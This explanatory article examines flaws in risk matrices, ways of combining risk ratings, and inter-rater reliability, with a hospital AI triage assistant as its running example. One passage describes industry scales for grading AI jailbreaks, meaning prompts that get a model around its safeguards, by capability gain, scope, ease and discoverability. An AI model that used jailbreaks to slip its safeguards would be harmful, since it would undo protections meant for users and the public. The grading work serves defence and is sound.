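| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Possible | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Likely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Almost certain | Low | Low | Medium | High | High |

### The rare but catastrophic cell

Most people would hesitate to use that grid for patients, because every "unlikely" harm is rated Low on it. That includes the unlikely death in the hospital's waiting room, which is rated High on the Australian grid.

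Part of Cox's result is hard to argue with. Pickering and Cowley give the example of a person being hit by a meteorite, which would be catastrophic but is so unlikely that no employer should spend money on preventing it. If a matrix rated every rare but severe risk as High, it would rank a meteorite strike above some risks that deserve attention.

The further conclusion that the cell has to be Low depends on the scale. If impact is capped at 1 and "rare" means a likelihood under 0.2, no rare risk can exceed 0.2. The British toolkit's impact scale has no such cap, so the same cell holds both a one-in-a-million chance of losing £1.1 million (an expected loss of £1.10) and a 4% chance of losing £1 billion. Neither Low nor High suits both risks. A Wolters Kluwer article makes a similar criticism of a severity table from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which puts one or two deaths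 in the same category as the loss of a full airliner. Safety staff most need a reliable rating in the cell for the highest severity and lowest likelihood, but the process-safety consultancy Primatech notes that this cell covers more of the range of possible risks than any other when bands grow by orders of magnitude.

The Australian grid is a compromise in which a rare, severe harm is Medium. It has 6 Low cells, 11 Medium and 8 High, compared with 17, 5 and 3 on the grid above. If its lines were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, it would pass two of Cox's tests. The largest Low risk and the smallest High risk would both be 0.16, so no High risk would be smaller than a Low one, and no small step would lead straight from Low to High. It would fail the test of consistent colouring, because an unlikely, severe harm is High and a possible, moderate one is Medium, though their risks would cover nearly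 the same range (0.16 to 0.40 and 0.16 to 0.36).

That is a fault only if the agency wanted ratings to follow likelihood times impact. If it wanted extra caution about severe outcomes, the grid provides it, but it can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Pickering and Cowley compare a risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and an impact of 0.5 (a product of 0.05) with one that has a likelihood of 0.05 and an impact of 0.65 (about 0.03). Their example grid rates the larger risk Medium and the smaller one High. The Australian grid, again assuming even spacing, would rate the larger Low and the smaller Medium.

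Once the nurse's check makes a death "rare", the hospital's project still needs a signature under the Australian grid, but under the grid that follows Cox's rules the risk is Low, the same as for a rare, insignificant harm. Some organisations avoid this by setting a minimum risk level for severe harms.

### How many pairs a matrix can put in order

Cox's most quoted finding is that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Pickering and Cowley show how such a figure arises on a 5 × 5 grid with 3 High cells and 17 Low ones, like the grid that follows Cox's rules. They multiply 3/25 by 17/25, get 8.2%, and conclude that more than 90% of the time the matrix can't correctly rank two risks.

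Both the calculation and the conclusion need adjusting. The product 3/25 × 17/25 is the chance that the first risk drawn is High and the second is Low. The reverse is equally likely, so the chance of drawing one of each is twice as large, about 16%. The grid does not rank all the other pairs wrongly, either. In about 52% of cases the two risks share a level, so the grid does not rank them. In the remaining 32%, exactly one of the risks is Medium, and the order is usually right but not guaranteed. A matrix of this kind therefore fails mostly by not distinguishing between risks, and less often by ranking them wrongly.

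These percentages assume that likelihood and impact are unrelated and that every value is equally common. If serious harms tend to be rare and minor ones frequent, the two are negatively correlated, and a matrix can do worse than a coin toss. Cox demonstrated this with a 2 × 2 grid. Harms that are low on both ratings are Low, harms that are high on both are High, and mixed cases are Medium. Suppose the dividing line on each scale is 0.5, and likelihood always equals 0.75 minus impact:

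| Impact | Likelihood | Risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.065 | Medium |

In this set-up, every Medium risk is below 0.125 and every Low risk is 0.125 or higher, so whenever the grid ranks one risk above another, the order is wrong. Random guessing would be right half the time.

This example is extreme, but negative correlation is common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that risk managers have worked hard to make the most serious hazards rare. They tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that can be passed on by blood transfusion, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, but their matrix, whose bands increased tenfold at each step, still grouped the infections sensibly.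 Epstein–Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while the risks rated low ran from 0.003 to 3. That thousandfold spread within one category shows range compression.

Vatanpour and colleagues got a reversal only after adding four invented infections that fitted the general pattern of the data. Two of these were rated medium with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, which were lower than the calculated risk of a real infection rated low. A reversal is therefore possible with realistic numbers, but none occurred among the real infections. The calculated risks are also only partly measurements, because the researchers used their own judgement to set the severity figures, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV.

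### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Cox's work is mathematical, while Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied the matrices that engineers publish. As JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* describes, they searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They dropped 120 from before 2000, kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use, and removed repeats of the same example. That left 30 papers, on subjects from equipment inspection to health and safety.

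In most of the papers, the colours broke the rules of consistency, so some red cells stood for smaller risks than some yellow ones. A higher number meant a worse risk in 25 of the papers, and a lower number did in the other 5. This choice can change the order of the risks. Suppose one harm has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 3, and another has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 2. If 5 is the worst category, multiplying the ratings gives 9 and 8, so the first harm is worse. If 1 is the worst category, the same harms are rated 3 and 3, and 2 and 4. They still score 9 and 8, but a lower score is now worse, so the second harm comes first.

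Thomas and his colleagues also varied the boundaries between categories and found that a small change could reorder the risks. The same is true of the British toolkit. If its "rare" band ended at 3% instead of 5%, the 4% chance of losing £50 million would be "unlikely". Its score would double from 5 to 10 and overtake the £30,000 risk, which scores 8. Two departments could reasonably choose different boundaries and spend their money on different risks.

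A third measure, the "lie factor", compares how large a difference looks in a graphic with how large it is in the data. On the toolkit's impact scale, for instance, £50 million is 5 and £30,000 is 2, so a loss more than 1,600 times as large looks two and a half times as large. None of the 30 papers contained enough numbers for the researchers to calculate it. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports instead that Bratvold's team analysed about 1,300 papers and found a lie factor above one in all of them. The two reports are hard to reconcile, and the JPT summary is the safer source because it explains how the papers were chosen.

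The study does not measure how much harm the faults did. The researchers chose papers that recommended matrices, all in one industry, and did not follow up the projects to see whether a bad ranking led to a bad decision. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and they argue that the people who recommend the method should have to supply one. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), their earlier master's thesis about the same 30 papers, calls the problems inherent in the structure of a matrix, while the JPT summary says that some of them can be corrected.

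### Replies to the critics

Defenders of risk matrices accept most of the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. Talbot (2023) argues that Cox and the oil-industry researchers tested badly designed matrices on problems that real organisations don't have, such as ranking thousands of random pairs. In his experience, a list of several hundred risks can usually be reduced to 30 to 50, of which fewer than 30 need action, and treating the top ten well also deals with most of the next 20.

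This deals with the "less than 10%" figure, which describes random points on a square and not a hospital's list of risks. Ties also matter less to a manager who only wants a shortlist, but a reversal can keep the largest risk off it. Under the British toolkit, a 4% chance of losing £1 billion would rank eleventh if a department had ten risks that scored 6.

Talbot's description of a real risk list also gives some support to Cox. He says organisations have either dealt with their likely and severe risks already or not survived them, and they rarely write down risks that are neither likely nor severe. If so, many of the remaining risks are either frequent and minor or rare and severe, which is the negative correlation that Cox warns about. Talbot expects most of the others to fall in the middle of the grid. He cites Douglas Hubbard's finding that 75% of the scores in a set of IT projects were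 3 or 4. A risk rated 3 or 4 on both likelihood and impact can only score 9, 12 or 16, so a large part of such a list would share three scores.

Another reply is that expected loss is the wrong standard. Wall, a critic of matrices, argues that a risk also depends on how the decision maker feels about the possible outcomes. In his example, officials decide whether to protect infrastructure against earthquakes over the next 20 years. By his calculation, the same cost forecast justifies action if they regard any cost above 20 units as a loss, but the risk is insignificant if they set that point above about 27.8.

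This reply does answer one objection to the Australian grid, because an agency that cares more about one death than about a hundred small delays has good reason to rate a severe harm above a moderate one with the same expected loss. It also means that a grid need not rate every rare catastrophe Low, since that requirement followed from treating risk as likelihood times impact.

It supports the British scores much less well. A 60% chance is 15 times a 4% chance, so ranking the £30,000 risk above the £50 million one makes sense only if losing £50 million is less than 15 times as bad as losing £30,000, which few finance directors would accept. People who worry especially about disasters would find the ranking even worse than the expected losses suggest.

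The most useful reply is that better scales shrink the errors. Vatanpour and colleagues cite E. S. Levine, who proposed logarithmic scales, the kind the National Risk Register uses for likelihood. Suppose a department combines the register's fivefold likelihood bands with money bands that also grow fivefold, starting from £10,000. It should then add the category numbers, because one step up either scale multiplies the expected loss by the same amount. The four losses come out like this:

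| Risk | Expected loss | British toolkit score | Total on fivefold bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing £1.1 million | £11,000 | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 60% chance of losing £30,000 | £18,000 | 8 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 4% chance of losing £50 million | £2 million | 5 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 4% chance of losing £1 billion | £40 million | 5 | 3 + 8 = 11 |

Within the closed bands, both range compression and rank reversal are now limited. Two risks with the same total can differ by at most a factor of 25 (5 × 5). A risk whose total is one point higher than another's can be up to five times smaller, but a risk whose total is two or more points higher can't be smaller. The department needs eight money bands instead of five to get these limits. If it multiplied the category numbers out of habit instead of adding them, some of the distortion would return, because categories 1 and 5 cover the same range of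 expected losses as 3 and 3 but have a product of 5 instead of 9.

Carmakers already work in roughly this way. Krisper explains that under the functional safety standard ISO 26262, engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability on logarithmic scales, then add the three ranks to find how strict the safety requirements must be. The boundaries between classes still matter to carmakers, because moving a borderline hazard from the strictest class to the next one down can halve development costs.

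Logarithmic bands also make rare catastrophes easier to rate. The cell for a 0.2–1% chance of losing between £31 million and £156 million contains expected losses from about £62,000 to £1.6 million. None of these is close to zero, so the department can rate the cell Medium or High without ranking its risks above worse ones. Catastrophes such as meteorite strikes remain a problem only in the lowest likelihood band, which still runs down to zero.

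Negative correlation between frequency and severity is harder to fix. On logarithmic bands, frequent minor harms and rare severe ones can all have the same total, so the grid no longer misleads people but may not help them distinguish the risks. Levine himself concluded that for such hazards matrices are "often uninformative and occasionally misleading". According to Vatanpour and colleagues, water suppliers in Alberta use another partial remedy. They assign a number to each frequency and consequence, then use the product to place each risk on the grid. This avoids colouring the cells by instinct, but the result still depends on the quality of the numbers.

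*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, shows how to derive warning levels from probability forecasts of a hazard's severity and how to check the warnings afterwards. Weather forecasters can do this because they have plenty of storms to check against, but a hospital with one AI assistant and an expected death every ten years has too few events.

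Talbot's last defence is that a matrix is only one input. Under ISO 31000, he says, an organisation evaluates its risks after analysing them and then decides how to spend its money, so a wrong colour needn't lead to a wrong decision. Vatanpour and colleagues would similarly use matrices to start a discussion but not let the output become the decision. Using a matrix this way doesn't remove its errors, but it gives people a chance to catch them. They lose that chance when a rule ties an action to a level, as it would if the hospital barred the assistant from seeing patients whenever a risk was High.

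The hospital can't simply add its own category numbers, because its impact levels have no fixed ratio between them. Instead, it can set the yearly frequency at which each harm changes level:

| Harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury with full recovery | Under 0.05 | 0.05–1.25 | 1.25 or more |
| Permanent injury | Under 0.01 | 0.01–0.25 | 0.25 or more |
| One death | Under 0.002 | 0.002–0.05 | 0.05 or more |

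An expected 0.1 deaths a year is High, and the nurse's check reduces it to 0.025, which is Medium. The thresholds for permanent injuries are five times those for deaths, so the table treats one death as equal to five permanent injuries. The hospital's board can see this ratio and change it if it disagrees.

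## Combining several impacts and several risks into one rating

The nurse's check lowers one risk to Medium, but the hospital's assistant could also leak patients' symptoms or run over budget. A single missed emergency can hurt a patient, the hospital's finances and its reputation. To get one rating for the whole project, the hospital has to combine the impacts of each risk and then combine the risks.

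### Several impacts from one risk

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lets teams either weight a risk's outcomes or use the highest impact score, and the choice affects how risks rank. Suppose a team scores a death after a missed emergency as 5 for harm to the patient, 4 for reputation, 3 for compensation and 2 for staff morale. The highest score is 5, and the average with equal weights is 3.5. The yearly chance of such a death is just under 10%, which scores 2 for likelihood, so the risk score is either 10 or 7. A 30% chance of overspending by £150,000 scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the death ranks above the overspend only if the team uses the highest impact score.

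The guidance does not set the weights. If the other three impacts shared the remaining weight equally, the death would outrank the overspend only if harm to the patient had more than three-quarters of the total weight.

Weighting by probability makes more sense for outcomes that exclude each other, such as a patient recovering or dying, than for impacts that happen together. Without staff morale on the list, the average impact of the death would be 4 instead of 3.5, so a team can lower a score by adding a minor consequence. Taking the highest impact avoids this, though it gives no extra weight to an event that is bad in several ways.

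The toolkit also lets teams weight whole risk scores by importance. In its example of an internal system, a department might care less about money and more about transparency. A department should set these weights before it sees the scores, because otherwise it could choose weights that put its risks in almost any order.

### Four rules for a whole system

Here are five of the assistant's risks, using the hospital's own thresholds for deaths:

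| Risk | Without the nurse's check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Death after the assistant marks an emergency as routine | High (0.1 a year) | Medium (0.025) |
| Death because false alarms delay a real emergency | Medium (0.02) | Medium (0.02) |
| Death because an outage slows the sorting of patients | Medium (0.015) | Medium (0.015) |
| Leak of patients' symptoms | Low | Low |
| Budget overrun | Low | Low |

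Averages and weighted sums need numbers, so the next table counts Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, although that spacing is arbitrary. The weighted sum weights each risk of death at 25% and each of the other two risks at 12.5%.

| Rule | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating | High | Medium |
| Average | 1.8 (Medium) | 1.6 (Medium) |
| Weighted sum | 2.0 (Medium) | 1.75 (Medium) |
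| Number of High ratings | 1 | 0 |
| Expected deaths a year, for comparison | 0.135 | 0.06 |

Averaging hides the High rating. It also lets a team lower the overall rating by listing more minor risks. If the team listed five more Low risks, such as a cracked tablet screen, the average without the check would fall from 1.8 to 1.4, which rounds to Low, even though the assistant would be just as dangerous.

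Weights have a limited effect. Even if the hospital put all the weight on the three risks of death, the sum without the check would be only 2.33, which is still Medium, because two of those risks are Medium and only one is High.

A weighted sum is more useful for comparing organisations, provided the separate scores stay visible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI developers on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. That total includes 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer and less than 25% for defining how much risk the company will accept, and neither score can be inferred from the total. The paper also gives reasons for all 780 individual scores.

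The result of a counting rule depends on its cut-off. If it takes two High ratings to stop a project, the assistant can go ahead without the nurse's check. A hospital could also count three Medium ratings as one High, which would flag the assistant even with the check. But a Medium risk of death can mean anything from 0.002 to 0.05 expected deaths a year, so this rule would also flag a system with three risks of 0.002, which total only 0.006.

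*Inherent risk assessment* requires Australian agencies to rate eight categories of risk and use the highest rating as the overall rating. Good ratings for privacy or reputation therefore can't offset a danger to the public. The drawback is that the other seven ratings don't affect the result, so an agency that cuts seven of its eight High ratings to Low is still rated High overall.

The highest-rating rule can also underrate several Medium risks that add up to a High one. With the nurse's check, every risk of death from the assistant is Medium, so the overall rating is Medium. But together these risks come to 0.06 expected deaths a year, which is above the hospital's threshold of 0.05 for High.

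A team can lower the rating by splitting a risk into smaller ones. Missed emergencies, for example, are rated High without the check. If the team lists missed heart attacks (0.04 deaths a year), strokes (0.03) and other emergencies (0.03) in separate rows, each row is rated Medium, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The hospital can fix both problems by adding up the expected number of events for each kind of harm, rating each total, and then taking the highest level across the kinds of harm. Expected numbers add up correctly even when the risks are related, as long as no death appears in two rows. Probabilities can't be added this way, because two 60% chances would total 120%. A team that has no numbers can get some of the same benefit from a single row for "a patient dies because of the assistant, by any route".

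Under this rule the assistant is still rated High after the nurse's check, so the hospital needs another safeguard. If backup tablets cut the deaths from outages to 0.003 a year, the total would be 0.048. That is barely Medium, and the estimates are too rough to rely on such a narrow margin.

British departments don't have to combine every risk into one rating. The toolkit's guidance has a separate scale of risk appetite for each category of risk, so a department can refuse almost any danger to people while accepting some financial risk. The guidance also mentions a dashboard that shows a system's risks overall, but gives no formula for combining them.

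### Scores with extra factors

Some schemes rate other factors in addition to likelihood and impact. An extra factor helps only if it contains information that those two ratings leave out; otherwise it counts the same thing twice.

The extra factor in NVIDIA's score of 1 to 64 is how hard a hazard is to detect and predict. It adds information if the hospital's team rates likelihood as how often the assistant makes a mistake, because that rate leaves out the nurse's ability to detect the mistake. If the team instead rates how often a patient dies, the likelihood already accounts for the nurse, and counting her again would cut the estimate from 0.025 deaths a year to about 0.006. Detection also has to come in time, since an easily detected heart attack is no less deadly if staff discover it an hour too late.

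Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a score with many more parts. They sorted over 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerability. Each group gets a likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how many incidents it has, and an impact from 1 to 5. A formula, *U* = 1 − e^(−*k* × likelihood × impact), turns the product into a number between 0 and 1, where *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. The final score adds five "modifiers":

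Score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*

*C* is the sensitivity of the context, *G* the level of governance, *T* the technical exposure, *E* the exposure of the setting where people use the system, and *R* the risk left after safeguards. An organisation can change the weights.

In the paper's main example, a public chatbot, the modifiers add about 0.438 to the score of all 29 groups, so they can't change the order of risks within one system. Discriminatory outcomes score highest, at 0.770. Feedback loop abuse has a likelihood of 0, so *U* is 0, but it still scores 0.438, more than half the top score. The zero likelihood is odd, since the researchers list three real incidents in that group. The modifiers affect the ranking only when someone compares systems, and there they can outweigh the rest of the score. With the paper's default values for a healthcare diagnostic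 assistant, they add about 0.563, so a problem with zero likelihood there outranks a chatbot problem with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 3, which scores 0.543.

The modifiers *C* and *G* overlap heavily, since both use the same range of values for each of the EU AI Act's high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk classes. One legal classification can therefore influence 30% of the weight, almost as much as likelihood and impact together. Possible breaches of the Act also raise the impact score, so the Act can be counted three times.

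*G* also makes better-governed systems look more dangerous. A higher value of *G* raises the risk score, and an organisation with externally audited AI management gets a higher value than one whose processes are only documented. *R* is easier to defend because it adds information about the system's own safeguards, which incident counts from other systems don't provide.

Muhammad and colleagues also designed the curve to amplify the worst combinations, but it flattens at the top. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to *U*, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. They then test how sensitive the score is to small changes in the ratings by running 10,000 simulations that vary the inputs, including likelihood and impact by up to 10% either way. However, a likelihood of 0 stays at 0 in every run.

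AI developers have recently started grading jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed rating them by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The proposal is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to grade software flaws from 0 to 10.

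Anthropic had already published a draft scale of its own in July, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risks. Assessors score a jailbreak on four factors:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
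- how easily an attacker could find the technique

The sum gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

The first factor measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, which an ordinary severity rating would miss. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. The same jailbreak would give them nothing today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, even if it is easy and widely known, which would otherwise add points.

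Anthropic also defines the last two factors so that they don't overlap. Discoverability covers how easily an attacker can get the technique, and ease of attack covers how easily they can use it once they have it. Ease of attack and capability gain probably still overlap somewhat. If a jailbroken model mixes many useless answers with the good ones, an expert has to sort them, which lowers the capability gain and also makes an attack more work.

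Adding the factors lets a low score on one offset a high score on another. A dangerous technique scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, but it could leak the next day. Anthropic's draft addresses some such cases by letting assessors raise the level above the one the sum gives. They can do this, for example, when a jailbreak combines with other known ones to create a materially worse risk, which scoring each jailbreak separately would not show.

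### Risks with a shared cause

Many AI systems run on the same few base models, so one fault can cause failures in many places at once. Suppose ten hospitals use the triage assistant, and each has a 1% chance a year of a faulty update that makes the assistant miss every emergency for three months. Such an update would cause about 50 missed emergencies and 1.25 expected deaths at each affected hospital.

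| | Ten separately maintained systems | One shared model, updated everywhere at once |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year, all hospitals | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Chance that five or more hospitals fail in the same year | About 1 in 40 million | 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths if the shared update is faulty | – | 12.5 |

Each hospital's form would look the same in both cases. Adding up expected deaths wouldn't distinguish them either, because a shared cause changes how many people die at once but doesn't change the average. The health authority that oversees the hospitals needs a separate row for "a faulty update to the shared model", listing the roughly 12 deaths it would cause. When it calculates the total, it should leave those deaths out of the hospitals' rows.

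The CORTEX list has no such row, and it ranks a possible cause below its effects. In the chatbot example, a compromised pretrained model, one of the 29 vulnerabilities, scores 0.682. Leaks of personal data score 0.756 and discriminatory outcomes 0.770, although a compromised model could cause both. A team working down the list would therefore address the leaks and discriminatory outcomes before the compromised model.

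According to the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is mapping the causes of common AI risks so that teams can treat those causes. The risk logs that departments share centrally should help officials choose which risks to map first. Officials could use this mapping to identify a model shared by several systems only if each log recorded the base model and supplier its system depends on.

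Safeguards can be more likely to fail when they are needed, and this does change the average. The estimate of 0.025 deaths a year assumes that the nurse catches three in four misses, whenever they happen. Suppose she catches nine in ten during quiet hours, which make up three-quarters of the year, and only three in ten during busy hours. Her average over all hours is still three in four. But if half of all misses happen in busy hours, she catches only 60% of them, and the expected deaths from missed emergencies rise to 0.04 a year. With the backup tablets in place, the assistant's total then rises from 0.048 to 0.063, and its rating returns to High.

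## Rating the risks, and how far raters agree

The rating of the hospital's assistant now depends on how many misses the nurse catches in busy hours. Nobody has measured this, so staff have to estimate it, and two people with the same evidence may give different estimates. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different people give the same case the same rating. When it is low, the assigned risk level depends partly on who did the rating.

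### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases that two people rate identically, but it can look good even when they never agree on which risks are serious. Suppose two clinicians rate two lists of 20 harms as High or Low:

| | Both say High | Both say Low | They disagree | Same rating | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 8 | 8 | 4 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Second list | 0 | 16 | 4 | 80% | −0.11 |

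Cohen's kappa allows for the matches that chance alone would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the first list, each clinician rates half the harms High. By chance they would match 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. On the second list, each clinician rates two harms High, but not the same two. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, which is higher than their actual agreement, so kappa is negative.

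Real ratings can also combine high agreement with a low kappa. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an AI model scored the risk level of 57 interactions twice under identical settings. It gave the same answer 88% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.16. On two other scales it matched itself slightly less often (84% and 81%), yet the kappas were 0.79 and 0.74. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a similar gap between agreement and kappa for two AI raters and attributes it to most items having received the same score.

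On scales with more than two levels, a weighted kappa penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of four levels counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Three other statistics are common:

- The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the cases. The rest comes from differences between raters and from random error.
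- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. It copes with any number of raters and with missing ratings.
- Kendall's W measures whether raters put the cases in the same order. It runs from 0 to 1.

These can give very different verdicts on the same ratings. Suppose one clinician rates four harms 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a stricter colleague rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5:

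| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical ratings | 0% |
| Kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, treating steps as equal | 0.71 |
| ICC for a single rater | 0.77 |
| Kendall's W | 1.00 |

A manager who only wants a shortlist can rely on W, because both clinicians would put the same harms at the top. But if the hospital stops any project with a High risk, the exact level matters, and W would not show that one clinician's ratings would stop more projects than the other's.

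### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers that language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing the scales. Then each worked alone, without knowing which of four models had written an answer, and scored it from 1 to 5 on eight scales. Two of the scales concerned harm:

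| Scale | What it measured | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm could be if the user followed the answer | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood | How probable it was that a user would act on harmful content | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |

The ICC for one rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales. Anything below 0.40 is poor under the guideline Jafari and colleagues use.

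Both harm scales differ somewhat from the axes of a risk matrix. The likelihood scale leaves out how many people would get such an answer and how often acting on it would injure them. The psychiatrists also had to picture the user for themselves, rather than rate one stated harm over a stated period. One said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." A team that rates a well-defined event might therefore agree more.

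The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the scales. In the published rubric, 5 means no harm on both, but the discussion treats high scores as more harm. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, the one whom the researchers describe as seeing the most harm saw very little, with averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. When most ratings cluster at the harmless end, reliability can be near zero even if the raters are seldom far apart, as with the second list of 20 harms. The clustering may also help explain why severity and likelihood were closely correlated (0.914), since any harmless answer should get a 5 on both scales. Jafari and colleagues instead take the correlation as a sign that the psychiatrists relied on an overall impression of risk.

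The researchers report that psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but in their own table disagreement was marginally higher for answers that could reinforce hallucinations. The average deviation was 0.602 points for those answers, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

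Jafari and colleagues argue that further training wouldn't remove the disagreement, because it came from different clinical philosophies. Their best example is a scale for how clearly an answer explained the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the AI reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the AI didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave an answer a 4, the first gave it a 2 in 163 of 170 cases.

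That is a real difference of opinion, but the rubric made it worse. Level 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role. Level 2 was for answers that had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment. An answer with no disclaimer that only recommended seeing a doctor fitted neither level. Whoever wrote the scale could have specified where such answers belong, even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about what a chatbot should say.

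Agreement was also low outside psychiatry. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), three clinicians rated the quality of each piece of diabetes advice. The ICC was 0.272 for one rater and 0.529 for the average of three. The psychiatrists' pooled figures were almost identical, at 0.269 and 0.525.

Averaging several raters' scores improves reliability by a predictable amount. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has a reliability of *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent under the guideline, would require averaging the ratings of nine psychiatrists at the pooled reliability, or 16 for likelihood alone. Few hospitals could spare that many, so it makes more sense to improve the question first.

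### Workshops with much higher figures

The 2024 paper "Farsight", which presents a tool that helps developers imagine how an AI feature could cause harm, also found little agreement. The study collected 989 possible harms from 42 participants, for features such as an email summariser and a maths tutor. Three of seven raters with experience in responsible AI then judged each harm, using a four-point scale to agree or disagree that it was likely to occur and that it would severely affect the person concerned. The average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. The two statements named no time period or number of users and didn't define "severely", so the raters had to decide these for themselves.

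Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, report much higher agreement on a similar task. Teams in 15 workshops listed the benefits and risks of a companion chatbot or a kidney allocation system, along with ways to reduce the risks. Each item was then rated by five people from a pool of 90, on scales that included probability (1 to 7) and severity (1 to 5). The researchers had recruited the pool online and screened it for regular AI use and for jobs in law or AI engineering. Kendall's W ranged from 0.69 to 0.85 and was 0.71 overall.

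These figures don't show that the raters were several times as reliable as the psychiatrists, because W ignores consistent differences in strictness, which were one of the psychiatrists' main problems. Chance agreement also produces a higher W. Five people ranking items at random would get a W of about 0.2 on average, compared with a kappa or alpha of about 0. A W of 0.71 among five raters corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.64 between two raters' rankings. That is still decent agreement, but the range also covers benefits, remedies and qualities such as novelty, so it doesn't show how well people agreed on the severity of risks.

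### Questions with visible answers

Raters tend to agree more when they can point to the thing they are rating. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) reports how well three AI judges agreed about the severity of different problems in 1,200 answers to patients:

| Problem in the answer | Alpha for severity |
|---|---|
| Stating a dose | 0.71 |
| Urgency and triage | 0.66 |
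| Contraindications | 0.62 |
| Telling the patient what treatment to take | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| High-alert medication | 0.19 |

The first four have explicit cues in the wording, while the last two require clinical judgement. Some of the difference could also come from how common each problem was, since these statistics can be lower when a problem is rare.

Human raters show a similar pattern. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters assessed how chatbots responded over many days to a user with worsening delusions. Alpha was 0.76 for the stage at which a chatbot recognised the problem, 0.35 for the emotional support it gave and 0.17 for a yes-or-no flag about referral. A yes-or-no question is therefore not automatically easier to agree on than a five-point scale, because raters still need to know what counts as a yes.

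Raters can agree very closely about suicide risk when the rubric is clear enough. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters independently sorted 20 posts into four levels of suicide risk. Their weighted kappas were between 0.938 and 0.957, and they never differed by more than one level. They were judging what a person had written, which is easier than predicting what an unseen reader will do with a chatbot's answer. The sample was also small, and quadratic weighting penalizes one-level differences only lightly.

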